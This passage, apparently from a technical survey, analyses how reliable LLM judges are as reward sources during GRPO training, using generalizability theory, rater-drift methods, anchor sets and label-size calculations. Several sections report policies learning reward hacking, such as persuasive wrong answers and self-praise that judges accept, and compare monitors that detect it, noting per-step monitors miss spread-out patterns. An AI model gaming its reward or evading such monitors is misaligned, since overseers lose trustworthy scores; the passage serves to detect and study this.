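$$X_{aj} = q_a + b_a + d_{aj} + \epsilon_{aj},$$

where $q_a$ is the true quality, $b_a$ is a bias that all the judges share, $d_{aj}$ is the judge's own disagreement and $\epsilon_{aj}$ is chance. The shared bias is the same for every judge, so the analysis can't separate it from quality. The component for answers is therefore the variance of $q_a + b_a$.

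For example, suppose true quality has a variance of 4, and the judges' individual disagreement and chance together add a variance of 1. With one judge and no shared bias, the generalizability coefficient is 4/5, or 0.80. If all the judges also like confident answers, and this preference has a variance of 4 and is unrelated to quality, the coefficient for one judge rises to 8/9, or 0.89, although half of the variance counted as true quality is bias. More judges would bring the coefficient closer to 1 without reducing the bias.

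The adversarial answers in Liu and colleagues' experiments show how this could happen in training. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 gave the answers high scores. A study that crossed only these two judges would have counted much of their shared error as answer quality.

Anand compared the judges' reliability with their agreement with human experts on SummEval, an older collection of machine-written news summaries. Going from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability, measured by the generalizability coefficient, from 0.711 to 0.959. The rank correlation with the consensus of three experts rose much less, from 0.596 to 0.710, and stopped improving over the last four designs tested. The judges' recovery of the experts' top three systems stayed between 23% and 32%, against 18.8% by chance.

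In the same data, AI judges disagreed with one another about the systems less than the human experts did. Relative to the differences between systems, the variance from this disagreement was 0.07 to 0.13 for the AI judges and 0.34 for the experts. These figures are consistent with the AI judges being more careful or sharing more biases. One possible shared bias is a preference for longer answers. On the public benchmarks that Anand studied, length accounted for 13% to 17% of the variance between systems. Some longer answers may deserve their higher scores, but agreement between judges can't show how many do.

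Reducing disagreement can still make scores more accurate when judges' errors differ. Messing compared AI verdicts with human votes on 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. Averaging three judges and five wordings raised agreement with the human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges scored answers separately, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared the answers directly.

Gold labels can reveal a judge's errors even when other judges make the same ones. Measured against gold labels in Zhu's experiment, the judge credited answers with 10.4% of the claims they had left out but missed only 0.1% of the claims they had made. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors.

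## How can judge variance be decomposed while the policy changes?

Variance components from a study of finished models may not hold during training, because training changes the answers that the judges score. To track these components, a developer can save the policy at intervals, collect answers from each checkpoint and have several judges score every answer. This design applies standard generalizability theory to a changing policy, which no published study appears to have done in full.

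The closest study, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), trained two small policies against several judges and checked the policies' answers against an answer key every five to ten steps, but only the judge that supplied a run's reward scored that run. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) decomposed the variance among 30 judges of phone-operating agents. It also trained policies, with a checkpoint every 50 steps, but didn't include the checkpoints in its variance analysis.

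### The design and its components

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to each of 50 held-out prompts at six checkpoints. Four judges score every answer under three wordings of their instructions, twice with each wording, which makes 57,600 scores. Checkpoints, prompts, judges and wordings are crossed. Answers are nested in prompt and checkpoint because the policy writes new ones each time, so the third answer at step 100 has no counterpart at step 200. A developer could save money by repeating only some of the scores.

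The policy should write these answers with the same sampling settings as in training. After 50 steps, one of Wang's policies had gained 23 points of accuracy when it sampled its words at random, as in training, but only 3.5 points when it always chose the most likely word, too little to distinguish from no change. The policy had mostly become more consistent, which a study of its most likely answers would have missed.

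| Component | What a large value means | Effect on a GRPO update |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Average scores changed during training | Cancels |
| Answer (within prompt and checkpoint) | Judges agree that some answers to a prompt are better | Drives the update |
| Judge | Some judges are stricter | Cancels |
| Prompt-by-judge | A judge is stricter on certain prompts | Cancels |
| Checkpoint-by-judge | Judges disagree about whether, or how much, the policy improved | Cancels |
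| Answer-by-judge | Judges disagree about which answers to a prompt are better | Distorts the update |
| Answer-by-wording | New instructions change which answers score highest | Distorts the update |
| Repeats | A judge changes its score for the same answer | Adds noise |

The checkpoint-by-judge component is the most useful for monitoring a run. In this invented example, three judges score the same answers from two checkpoints, and each figure is an average over many answers.

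| | Step 0 | Step 400 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| Judge 2 | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Judge 3 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Mean | 5 | 6 | +1 |

Judge 3 is the strictest, but its strictness doesn't affect the change it measures. The checkpoint-by-judge component comes from the differences between the judges' measured changes of +3, +1 and −1. Analysis of variance gives a mean square of 1.5 for checkpoints and 2 for the interaction, so the estimated checkpoint component is (1.5 − 2)/3, which is negative and by convention counts as zero. When judges disagree this much, an average gain of one point is no evidence that the policy improved.

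Generalizability theory usually treats judges as interchangeable draws from a pool. That assumption fails if judge 1 supplied the reward, because training specifically raised judge 1's score. The developer should then compare judge 1 with the other two, whose average change is zero, instead of averaging all three. Liu and colleagues saw such a gap open between the non-reasoning training judges and the reference judge.

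### Which errors reach the update

Take one group of answers to the same prompt. A judge's score for answer $i$ is

$$X_i = q_i + b_i + k + d_i + e_i,$$

where $q_i$, $b_i$, $d_i$ and $e_i$ are quality, shared bias, this judge's own preference and chance, as before. The new term $k$ covers everything that is the same for the whole group, including the judge's severity and its general opinion of this checkpoint. Subtracting the group mean removes $k$:

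$$X_i-\bar X = (q_i-\bar q)+(b_i-\bar b)+(d_i-\bar d)+(e_i-\bar e).$$

*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves the same result for any constant added to a group's rewards. The cancellation can also remove a reward the developer wants to give. For example, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that if every answer in a group earns credit because at least one is correct, GRPO learns nothing from that credit.

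In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, two judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter model differed more in the accuracy of their scores than in their rankings. One judge's stated probabilities had a calibration error of 0.141, against 0.074 for the other, partly because it generally scored answers too low. In groups with a single correct answer, the judges ranked it first 52% and 59% of the time. The policies trained on their scores reached 75.5% and 76.8% on a mathematics test, a difference within the margin of error.

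Severity cancels only if it is the same for every answer in the group. When a judge scores each answer in a separate call, its standard may shift between calls. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) scored 500 groups of eight answers four times and found that rewards varied less when the judge ranked a group's answers together than when it scored them separately.

A judge's severity also matters once scores reach the top of the scale. Suppose four answers deserve 7, 8, 9 and 10 out of 10, and a lenient judge adds two points to each but can't exceed 10. The judge then gives 9, 10, 10 and 10, so the scores no longer distinguish the best three answers.

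| Deserved score | Advantage from an accurate judge | Lenient judge's score | Advantage from the lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −1.34 | 9 | −1.73 |
| 8 | −0.45 | 10 | +0.58 |
| 9 | +0.45 | 10 | +0.58 |
| 10 | +1.34 | 10 | +0.58 |

The lenient judge rewards the third-best answer as much as the best one. If it added three points, all four answers would score 10 and the policy would learn nothing from them. A pass-or-fail judge gives only two scores, so a change in its severity can always change which answers pass.

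Many judges give high scores even without training pressure. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen3 judges gave most mathematical solutions scores near 10. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge using a five-point scale gave the better of two answers a higher score only 50.1% of the time. Many of the remaining pairs were ties.

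A finer scale can reduce ties. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained some policies with judges that marked each criterion pass or fail, and others with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. The ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings and a higher average test score in 10 of 16 comparisons, although they weren't consistently more accurate. *EFRame* (2025) warns that when all the answers in a group tie on correctness, a small reward for length or format determines the advantages.

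Disagreement between judges about individual answers doesn't cancel out. In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) averaged the scores of two judges, then replaced the reward with the group mean wherever the judges strongly disagreed. This gave the disputed answers, about 5% of the total, an advantage of zero. The resulting policy scored 0.347 on HealthBench, compared with 0.307 for plain averaging. They tried several disagreement thresholds and reported the best, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

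### How disagreement moves between components

The checkpoint-by-judge component doesn't affect the current update, but earlier updates can cause it. Suppose the training judge adds two points to any answer that contains self-praise, and a second judge ignores self-praise. If a share $s$ of the answers contain self-praise, the training judge's average score is $2s$ points too high. Within a group, the variance of the bonus is $4s(1-s)$.

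| Share of answers with self-praise | Variance of the bonus within a group | Average gap between the judges |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.1 points |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 point |
| 95% | 0.19 | 1.9 points |

The judges disagree most about individual answers in the middle of the run. By the end, nearly every answer earns the bonus, so disagreement within groups is back to its starting level, but the gap between the judges' averages is 19 times its starting size. A developer who measured only the disagreement within groups could conclude that the judge was as reliable as at the start. Pooling the checkpoints would also hide the change, so the developer should estimate the answer-by-judge component separately for each checkpoint.

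### Comparing one checkpoint with another

If the same judge scores both checkpoints, its severity cancels out of the difference between them, as long as the scores stay below the maximum. Severity matters when the developer changes judges during the run or compares scores with a fixed target. In the example with three judges, using judge 1 at step 0 and judge 3 at step 400 would make an average gain of one point look like a loss of two. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences in severity between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance of MT-Bench scores under the default settings.

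The checkpoint-by-judge component doesn't cancel. For one wording and one run, and leaving out the three-way interaction, the variance of the measured difference between two checkpoints is

$$2\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{cj}}{n_j}+\frac{\sigma^2_{cp}}{n_p}+\frac{\sigma^2_{a}}{n_p n_a}+\frac{\sigma^2_{aj}+\sigma^2_e}{n_p n_a n_j}\right).$$

$c$ stands for checkpoint, $p$ for prompt, $a$ for answer, $j$ for judge and $e$ for chance. Sampling more answers to each prompt shrinks only the last two terms, while adding prompts shrinks every term except the first. Anand found the same limit for benchmarks, with systems in place of checkpoints.

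Suppose the components are 0.04, 0.5, 1.0, 0.25 and 0.25, in the order of the formula. With 200 prompts, eight answers to each and one judge, the standard error of the difference is 0.295 points. Doubling the number of prompts lowers it only to 0.289, while adding a second judge lowers it to 0.216.

### Why reliability can fall when the judge stays the same

Reliability also falls when the answers become more similar in quality, an effect that specialists in testing call *range restriction*. For answers to one prompt, with $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ repeats, the generalizability coefficient is

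$$E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma^2_q}{\sigma^2_q+\sigma^2_{aj}/n_j+\sigma^2_e/(n_j n_r)}.$$

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, derive what such errors do to GRPO. For an answer whose quality is one standard deviation above the group mean, the chance of a positive advantage is

$$F\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_q}{\sigma^2_{\text{error}}\,(1-1/G)}}\right),$$

where $F(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution below $z$, $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the error part of the denominator in the coefficient, and $G$ is the group size. The table applies both formulas to an invented training run with groups of eight.

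| Situation | Quality | Answer-by-judge | Residual | Coefficient | Chance of a correct push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 93% |
| Later, with more similar answers | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 75% |
| Later, with more disagreement too | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 70% |
| The same, with four repeats of one judge | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 72% |
| The same, with four independent judges | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 85% |

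Between the first two rows, the coefficient falls by more than half even though the judge's errors stay the same size. As Zhu found with checklists, a coefficient alone can't show whether the judge or the spread of the answers has changed. A developer should therefore report the variance components alongside the coefficient.

Four repeats help little because they reduce only the residual. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), scores varied about 13 times as much between judges as between two runs of one judge. Four judges help much more, but only if their preferences are independent. The last column treats all errors as random. A judge's own preference can recur on the next prompt, so over many updates it can do more harm than these percentages suggest.

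Answers seem to become more alike as models improve. *CyclicJudge* reports that the variance between a model's answers to the same MT-Bench prompt was lower for more capable models. Wang's policies similarly became more consistent within a training run. And in *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), judges assessing a simulated spacecraft landing did little better than chance when two options were nearly equal, whether they scored, ranked or compared them.

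GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which amplifies small differences. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained a recommendation model with a reward based on how many people had named an item. If only one list in a group contained a named item, that list got the same advantage whether one person in 40 had named the item or all 40 had. One such run broke down after about 850 steps, although another, with a control on length, trained normally.

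### Reliability for different kinds of answer

Average reliability across all answers can hide lower reliability on one kind of answer. Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, tested for this with 24 automatic essay scorers, made by combining six language models with four scoring methods. Every scorer graded two pieces of writing from each of 300 learners of English. The scorers differed little in severity but disagreed considerably about particular learners and essays.

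Gui sorted the essays into three groups by entropy, a measure here of how varied and unpredictable the words are. The index of dependability was 0.876 for the lowest group, 0.867 for the middle one and 0.838 for the highest. The decline was small, but reaching 0.80 took 16 scorers for the highest group and 12 for each of the others. The average distance from the examiners' marks was almost the same in all three groups, so ordinary accuracy figures did not reveal the decline. Sorting by length gave a similar pattern, with the longest essays scored least dependably. That could matter in training, since the answers in one of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs nearly tripled in length.

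Gui also tested scorers trained on essays from the 2000 exam on 78 learners from the 2001 exam, which had different questions. The generalizability coefficient hardly changed, from 0.773 to 0.769, but the index of dependability fell from 0.763 to 0.533. The scorers still ranked learners about as consistently, but their average scores shifted by 1.64 points on a 0–15 scale, and some scoring methods shifted much more than others. If AI judges behave similarly, comparisons of average scores between checkpoints could become unreliable while rankings within a group remain usable. But Gui's scorers were small models fitted to examiners' marks, and the learners had not trained against them.

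Better answers can also be harder to score consistently. Zheng and colleagues rewrote travel plans without changing their content and had three judges score every version. For trips with eight travellers, the variance between versions was 1.10 for medium and good plans but 0.25 for poor ones, probably because poor plans scored near the bottom of the scale. The same judge's scores could therefore become noisier as a policy improved from poor plans to good ones.

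*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) found that judges were much worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones on hard questions, which the answering models seldom got right. This remained true when the judge saw the same mix of correct and wrong answers. A developer should therefore estimate the variance components separately for easy and hard prompts, as well as for each checkpoint.

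### Adding gold labels

The crossed design still counts a bias that all the judges share as quality. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses a statistical model to separate the effects of judges and test conditions, but states that its estimate of an answer's merit is the panel's consensus, not a measure of correctness. In Liu and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges, for example, the checkpoint-by-judge component could have been small even though the answers were adversarial.

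If a developer has gold labels for a random sample of answers at every checkpoint, they can subtract the gold label from each score and decompose the errors instead of the scores. A checkpoint effect in the errors means that the judges as a group have started to score the policy's answers too high or too low. An answer effect means that all the judges make similar errors on particular answers.

In one of Wang's pairings, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% over 150 steps while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The gap between them grew from 24 to 66 points, which would not have been visible from the judge's scores alone. With 200 test problems, each accuracy figure had a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a sample of that size can detect only large changes.

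Which answers the developer should label depends on what they want to measure. To measure changes in the average error, labeling one answer to each of many prompts gives the most information per label. To measure how well the judge ranks answers within a group, the developer needs labels for several answers to the same prompt.

Gold labels can also become less accurate as the policy changes. Wang's software took the number after a special marker as the final answer, or the last number in the text if there was no marker. Some policies stopped using the usual format during training. Wang checked 300 of their answers that the judge had accepted but the software had marked wrong. The software had misread 17 of them, 12 of which came from a single pairing of policy and judge. Without that check, these errors would have looked like false acceptances by the judge.

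## How can one tell whether the judge or the policy has changed?

If a judge accepts 60% of a policy's answers at step 100 and 75% at step 400, the policy may have improved, it may have learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepts, or the judge may have become more lenient. The acceptance rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Examination boards face a similar problem when essay scores rise from one year to the next, and they have developed ways to tell whether students have improved or examiners have become more lenient.

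### Rater drift in human scoring

Testing specialists use the term *rater drift* for a change over time in how a person scores. Most research on drift concerns changes in severity, but Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, found other forms in the scoring of a 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature. As the scoring progressed, some raters' accuracy changed, while others began to use the points on the scale differently.

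A correction for severity can go out of date. *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* (Harik, Clauser and colleagues, 2009) studied the clinical skills exam for US doctors and found that estimates of an examiner's severity could become much less useful over several months, and that adjusting scores with them sometimes did more harm than good. Drift can be small, though. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay scoring became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others, with a total effect of less than one point on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points.

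The usual way to measure drift is *trend scoring*, in which current scorers mark old work again. NAEP, a US programme that tracks students' performance over time, gives its scorers responses from a previous assessment and compares the new scores with the old ones. The responses are the same, so a consistent difference must come from the scoring. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, note that the same comparison applies when software replaces human scorers or an older version of the software. For an AI judge, the equivalent is an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of answers that the judge rescores at intervals.

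A poor choice of anchors can make an unchanged judge appear to drift. Suppose a judge accepts each of a set of borderline answers about half the time, and a developer builds an anchor set from 90 answers that the judge accepted on the first run and 10 that it rejected. On the next run the judge accepts about 50 of the 100, so it seems to have become much stricter. Donoghue and Sgammato give a similar example and warn that the standard paired t-test is misleading when the original scores determine which responses go into the set.

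Their solution needs a second set of scores from the original occasion. They compare this second set with the later rescoring, looking only at responses that first received a particular score. A developer can do the same by running the judge twice on the anchor set at the start. In the example, the second run would also accept about 50 answers, so the later result would show no drift.

### A scoring model with a term for time

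Comparing averages works when every rater scores the same work. In a large exam, each rater sees only some of the students, so specialists often use the *many-facet Rasch model* to estimate quality and severity together. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, describes a version with a term for time. In terms of the odds between two neighbouring scores, it is

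$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = D\,(\theta_j-\beta_i-\beta_r-\beta_t-d_k).$$

- $P_k$ is the probability that the rater gives a score of $k$.
- $\theta_j$ is the ability of student $j$ or, for an AI judge, the quality of answer $j$.
- $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of task $i$.
- $\beta_r$ is the severity of rater $r$.
- $\beta_t$ is the raters' average extra severity in period $t$.
- $d_k$ is the difficulty of moving from a score of $k-1$ to $k$.
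- $D$ is a constant, 1.7, that brings the model's curve close to a normal distribution.

The terms inside the brackets share one scale, so half a point of extra severity lowers scores as much as a half-point drop in quality. If the terms add to zero, the rater is equally likely to give either of the two scores. Half a point of extra severity then lowers the chance of the higher score from 50% to 30%.

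The time term describes the average change across all raters. To find out which rater has drifted, researchers replace $\beta_r+\beta_t$ with $\beta_{rt}$, a separate severity for each rater in each period. Uto also assumes that a rater's severity in one period is close to that in the previous period:

$$\beta_{rt} \sim N(\beta_{r,t-1},\,\sigma_r),$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the typical size of rater $r$'s changes. This makes the estimates more precise when severity changes gradually. It suits a tired examiner better than an AI judge whose supplier replaces the model overnight.

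Gradual drift is hard to detect even with a suitable statistical model. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford applied Rasch methods to simulated scores in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*. The methods had more than a 50% chance of detecting drift from practice or fatigue only when it was very large.

The standard model also gives each rater one severity level for all the work in a period, so it can't represent a judge that is generally strict but accepts one kind of bad answer. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) adds a term for each rater's bias towards each person they score. For an AI judge, this term would correspond to the answer-by-judge component.

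In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the standard model separately to scores from people and from 17 AI judges on 1,600 news summaries. To see what remained after the model removed severity, they measured how far the actual scores were from its predictions. By this measure, 75% of summaries were "hard" for the AI judges to rate for factual consistency, compared with 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. An AI judge adjusted to match people's severity may therefore still have trouble with different answers than people do.

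### When every rater's standards change together

The model can't separate answer quality from judge severity if every answer is new at each checkpoint. Suppose all the answers at step 400 were half a point better than the model estimated, and all the judges were half a point stricter. The two changes cancel in the formula, so the model would predict the same scores, and more scores of the same kind would not help. Rescoring old answers solves the problem because their quality is the same at both checkpoints.

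Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, describe this problem in a deployed AI agent that interviews job applicants by video. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings between March and August 2026. One reviewer worked throughout, and a second joined in May and scored about half of each later batch. The second reviewer scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. The raw scores therefore showed almost no trend, but after adjusting for the reviewers and smoothing the results, Zhang and Esposito estimated that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations.

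| Change from 9 May to 10 August | Standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Estimated improvement in the agent | +0.48 |
| Effect of the stricter reviewer's larger share | −0.34 |
| Change in raw scores | +0.13 |

(The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

A single correction for the second reviewer would not have been enough, because the gap between the reviewers was 1.40 standard deviations for the agent's response delays but only 0.13 for the structure of its conversations.

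The adjustment works only if the reviewers kept the same standards. The gap between their scores was fairly steady, at 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations in the nine batches they both scored, but it would also have been steady if both had become more lenient together. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that they could not tell from the ratings whether this had happened or the agent had improved. They could have checked by having the reviewers rescore some of the March recordings in August.

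They also looked for evidence that didn't depend on the reviewers. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. The drop supports the direction of the change but not its size, because applicants may also have become less willing to complain. During training there are usually no customers to complain, so the nearest equivalent is a set of similar tasks with answer keys or tests.

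Zhang and Esposito recommend treating each version of an AI judge as a separate rater. Several judges could drift together if a developer edits the rubric they all use, or if they run on the same supplier's model. The people who provide gold labels can drift too. A developer can check for this by mixing previously labelled answers into each new batch without telling the labellers which ones they are.

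Another approach is to use human ratings to fix the scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) took 70 social media comments with more than 200 human ratings each and used those ratings to set a fixed hatefulness score for each comment. They then estimated the severity of nine AI models on that scale. Fixing the scores prevents a difference in severity from being attributed to the comments. To use this method on a changing policy, a developer would also need human ratings of its new answers.

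### When a supplier updates the judge

In Sunkavalli's study of Portuguese essays, which used a 1,000-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than people did and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower, a gap of 219 points. The 12 judges included five pairs of older and newer models from the same company, which show how much an update can change a judge's severity.

| Older and newer model | Change in average score | Detected by rescoring 20 essays? |
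|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | +45 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | −133 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | −19 | No, needs about 100 |
| Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | Yes |

All five changes were too large to be due to chance. They had no consistent direction, even within a model family. Claude Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next.

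The last column comes from a test in which Sunkavalli compared both models' scores for the same essays. With 20 essays, the test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger changes. So few essays are enough because comparing scores for the same essay removes the effect of differences in quality between essays. The difference between the two models' scores for an essay had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair, so the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of about 11 to 23 points. That is small enough to detect a shift of 133 points but not one of 19.

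Agreement with human scores changed measurably in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had expected updates to change only severity. A developer could therefore also detect updates by tracking agreement, but this takes more essays than tracking severity. For the largest Sonnet change, checking agreement on 20 essays had a 77% chance of detecting the update and would not have shown whether the judge had become stricter or more lenient.

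Anchor sets can also help correct for a judge update. If Sonnet 4.5 scored a group of essays and Sonnet 4.6 rescored them, the essays would seem to have become 133 points worse. Calibrating each version on 100 essays with human scores removed this false decline on average, with a typical error of 6.6 points. But one correction for all essays may not be enough. On two of four sets of English essays, all 11 judges that Sunkavalli tested marked strong essays more harshly, relative to people, than weak ones.

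The judges ran on Amazon's hosting platform, so some of the changes may come from the software that runs the models. A supplier can also withdraw a model. During the study, Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli's account. Sunkavalli was sending every judge the same 12 essays at intervals, and noticed the problem when Sonnet 4 scored none of them.

Under GRPO, a uniform change in severity would mostly cancel out, but the reported reward would still jump or drop suddenly.

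### Why a frozen judge passes every test on old answers

If a judge has frozen weights, fixed instructions and no randomness, it gives an anchor set the same scores at step 400 as at step 0. The anchor check can't fail, whatever the policy has learned. Suppose wrong answers fall into several types. The judge's false-positive rate at step $t$ is

$$f_t=\sum_k w_{kt}\,f_k,$$

where $w_{kt}$ is the share of wrong answers that belong to type $k$, and $f_k$ is how often the judge accepts that type. Freezing the judge fixes every $f_k$, but training changes the shares.

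Suppose the judge accepts 5% of ordinary errors and 80% of persuasive ones. If the policy makes only ordinary errors at first, the false-positive rate starts at 5%. It rises to 10% when one wrong answer in 15 is persuasive, and to 42.5% when half of the wrong answers are. The rate on an anchor set from the start of training stays at 5% throughout. Zhou's experiment with a frozen judge produced this kind of rise.

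To detect this, a developer needs gold labels for answers that the current policy has just written. With these and the anchor set, the developer can usually tell whether the judge or the policy has changed.

| | False-positive rate on new answers is steady | False-positive rate on new answers has risen |
|---|---|---|
| **Anchor scores are steady** | No sign of either problem. A higher average score probably reflects better answers. | Policy shift. The policy now writes more answers that the judge wrongly accepts. |
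| **Anchor scores have changed** | Judge drift that has not made false acceptances more common, or whose effect a change in the policy's answers has offset. | Judge drift, possibly together with policy shift. |

If the judge can change, steady anchor scores don't completely rule out drift. A new version might grade ordinary answers as before but be easier to fool with an exploit missing from the anchor set. Adding some labelled answers from each checkpoint to the anchor set reduces this risk, as long as the original anchors stay for comparison. The developer should also track how often the judge rejects correct answers, because a judge that has become too strict would appear in the table as drift without a rise in false acceptances.

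When both measures have changed, the developer can run the old and new judges on wrong answers from both checkpoints. The figures in this invented example are false-positive rates.

| | Answers from step 0 | Answers from step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge as it was at step 0 | 5% | 12% |
| Judge as it is at step 400 | 9% | 20% |

The rate has risen 15 points, from 5% to 20%. The policy's new answers raise it by 7 points when the old judge scores them, and the changes to the judge raise it by 4 points on the old answers. The other 4 points arise only when the new judge scores the new answers. This comparison requires access to the old judge, so a developer whose judge learns alongside the policy should save a copy of the judge at every checkpoint. If the judge is a hosted model, the old version may no longer be available.

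### Ways to watch a run

Gold labels are the most direct check, provided they don't influence the judge. If the developer uses them to revise the rubric, the judge may improve on the labelled answers without improving on others, as happened with the code-grading prompt that Wahi tuned on 15 directories. Similarly, if the developer uses the labels to help decide when to stop training, they will tend to stop at a checkpoint where the labelled sample happened to look good. A separate set of labels for the final evaluation avoids this.

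A reference judge costs less and can score many more answers at every checkpoint. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, a reference panel revealed a decline that the training judge's reward did not show. But the policies in Liu and colleagues' study also fooled the reference judge, so agreement between a training judge and a reference judge does not prove that the answers are good.

Using both methods can reduce the number of labels. Suppose the training judge accepts 1,000 answers and the reference judge disputes 60 of them. People label all 60, along with 100 chosen at random from the other 940. If 40 of the disputed answers and 3 of the random 100 are wrong, then about 28 of the 940 are probably wrong too, which makes about 68 errors in all. Both judges missed those 28, and labelling only the disputed answers would have missed them too. With a sample of only 100, though, the true number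 of errors among the 940 could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 80.

A language model can also search the training log for signs of reward hacking. Wang and colleagues built such an agent and tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which the policy had learned to exploit a hidden bonus for a superficial feature. The agent could see the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. It compared early and late answers, suggested a feature the policy might be exploiting, and measured how common that feature was at different steps. It then narrowed down when the feature began to spread and read high-scoring answers to check its explanation.

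| Detector | Runs in which it found hacking | Total error in dating the onset |
|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent with Qwen3.5-Plus | 6 of 6 | 120 steps |
| Log-reading agent with Qwen3.5-397B | 6 of 6 | 167 steps |
| General coding agent (four models) | 6 of 6 | 198–420 steps |
| Monitor that reads each step separately | 3 of 6 | 217 steps over three runs |
| The same monitor with access to the scores | 3 of 6 | 300 steps over three runs |

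The best version of the agent misdated the onset by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the run with a fixed layout, where its date was 82 steps too late. The correct date for that run was unclear, ranging from step 301 to step 443 depending on which of the researchers' thresholds was used. On the other five runs, the average error was less than 8 steps. The monitors that read each step separately probably did worse because a polite closing or a word of self-praise looks normal in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when it appears in many.

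All six runs involved hacking, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. They measure how accurately it dated the onset, but not how soon afterward it could have warned the developer. Each run had one planted bias, and all the biases were visible in the text. A plausible factual error might be much harder to find by reading the log. The agent is therefore most useful for suggesting which answers people should check.

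### How many labels a check needs

To compare false-positive rates at two checkpoints, a developer needs roughly

$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,[f_1(1-f_1)+f_2(1-f_2)]}{(f_2-f_1)^2}$$

labelled wrong answers from each. Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two rates. For a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, $z_\alpha$ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting a real change, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%,

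$$n=\frac{7.85\times(0.0475+0.09)}{0.0025}\approx 430.$$

| Rise in the false-positive rate | Labelled wrong answers per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 5% to 7% | 2,200 |
| 5% to 10% | 430 |
| 5% to 20% | 70 |
| 65% to 89%, as in Zhou's frozen-judge test | 45 |

These figures count only wrong answers, but the developer has to label correct answers too in order to find them. If the policy is right 60% of the time, finding 430 wrong answers takes about 1,075 labels, and at 90% accuracy it takes 4,300. Choosing harder prompts reduces the number of labels needed, and those prompts are also where exploitation appeared in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues. The developer should use the same prompts, or at least the same mix of difficulty, at both checkpoints, because a change in the questions could also change the rate.

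A larger sample at the start means later checks need fewer labels. If it establishes the initial 5% rate almost exactly, about 200 wrong answers at each later checkpoint are enough to detect a rise to 10%. But repeated checks need more labels. With ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Reducing the risk to 0.5% per comparison brings the total below 5%, but raises the number of wrong answers needed per checkpoint from 430 to about 730.

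The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. A judge that accepts one wrong answer to a prompt may be more likely to accept others to the same prompt. With $m$ wrong answers per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between verdicts on them, the required sample grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. If $m$ is 8 and $\rho$ is 0.3, the factor is 3.1, so 430 answers provide about as much information as 140 independent ones. Labelling one answer to each of many prompts avoids this loss.

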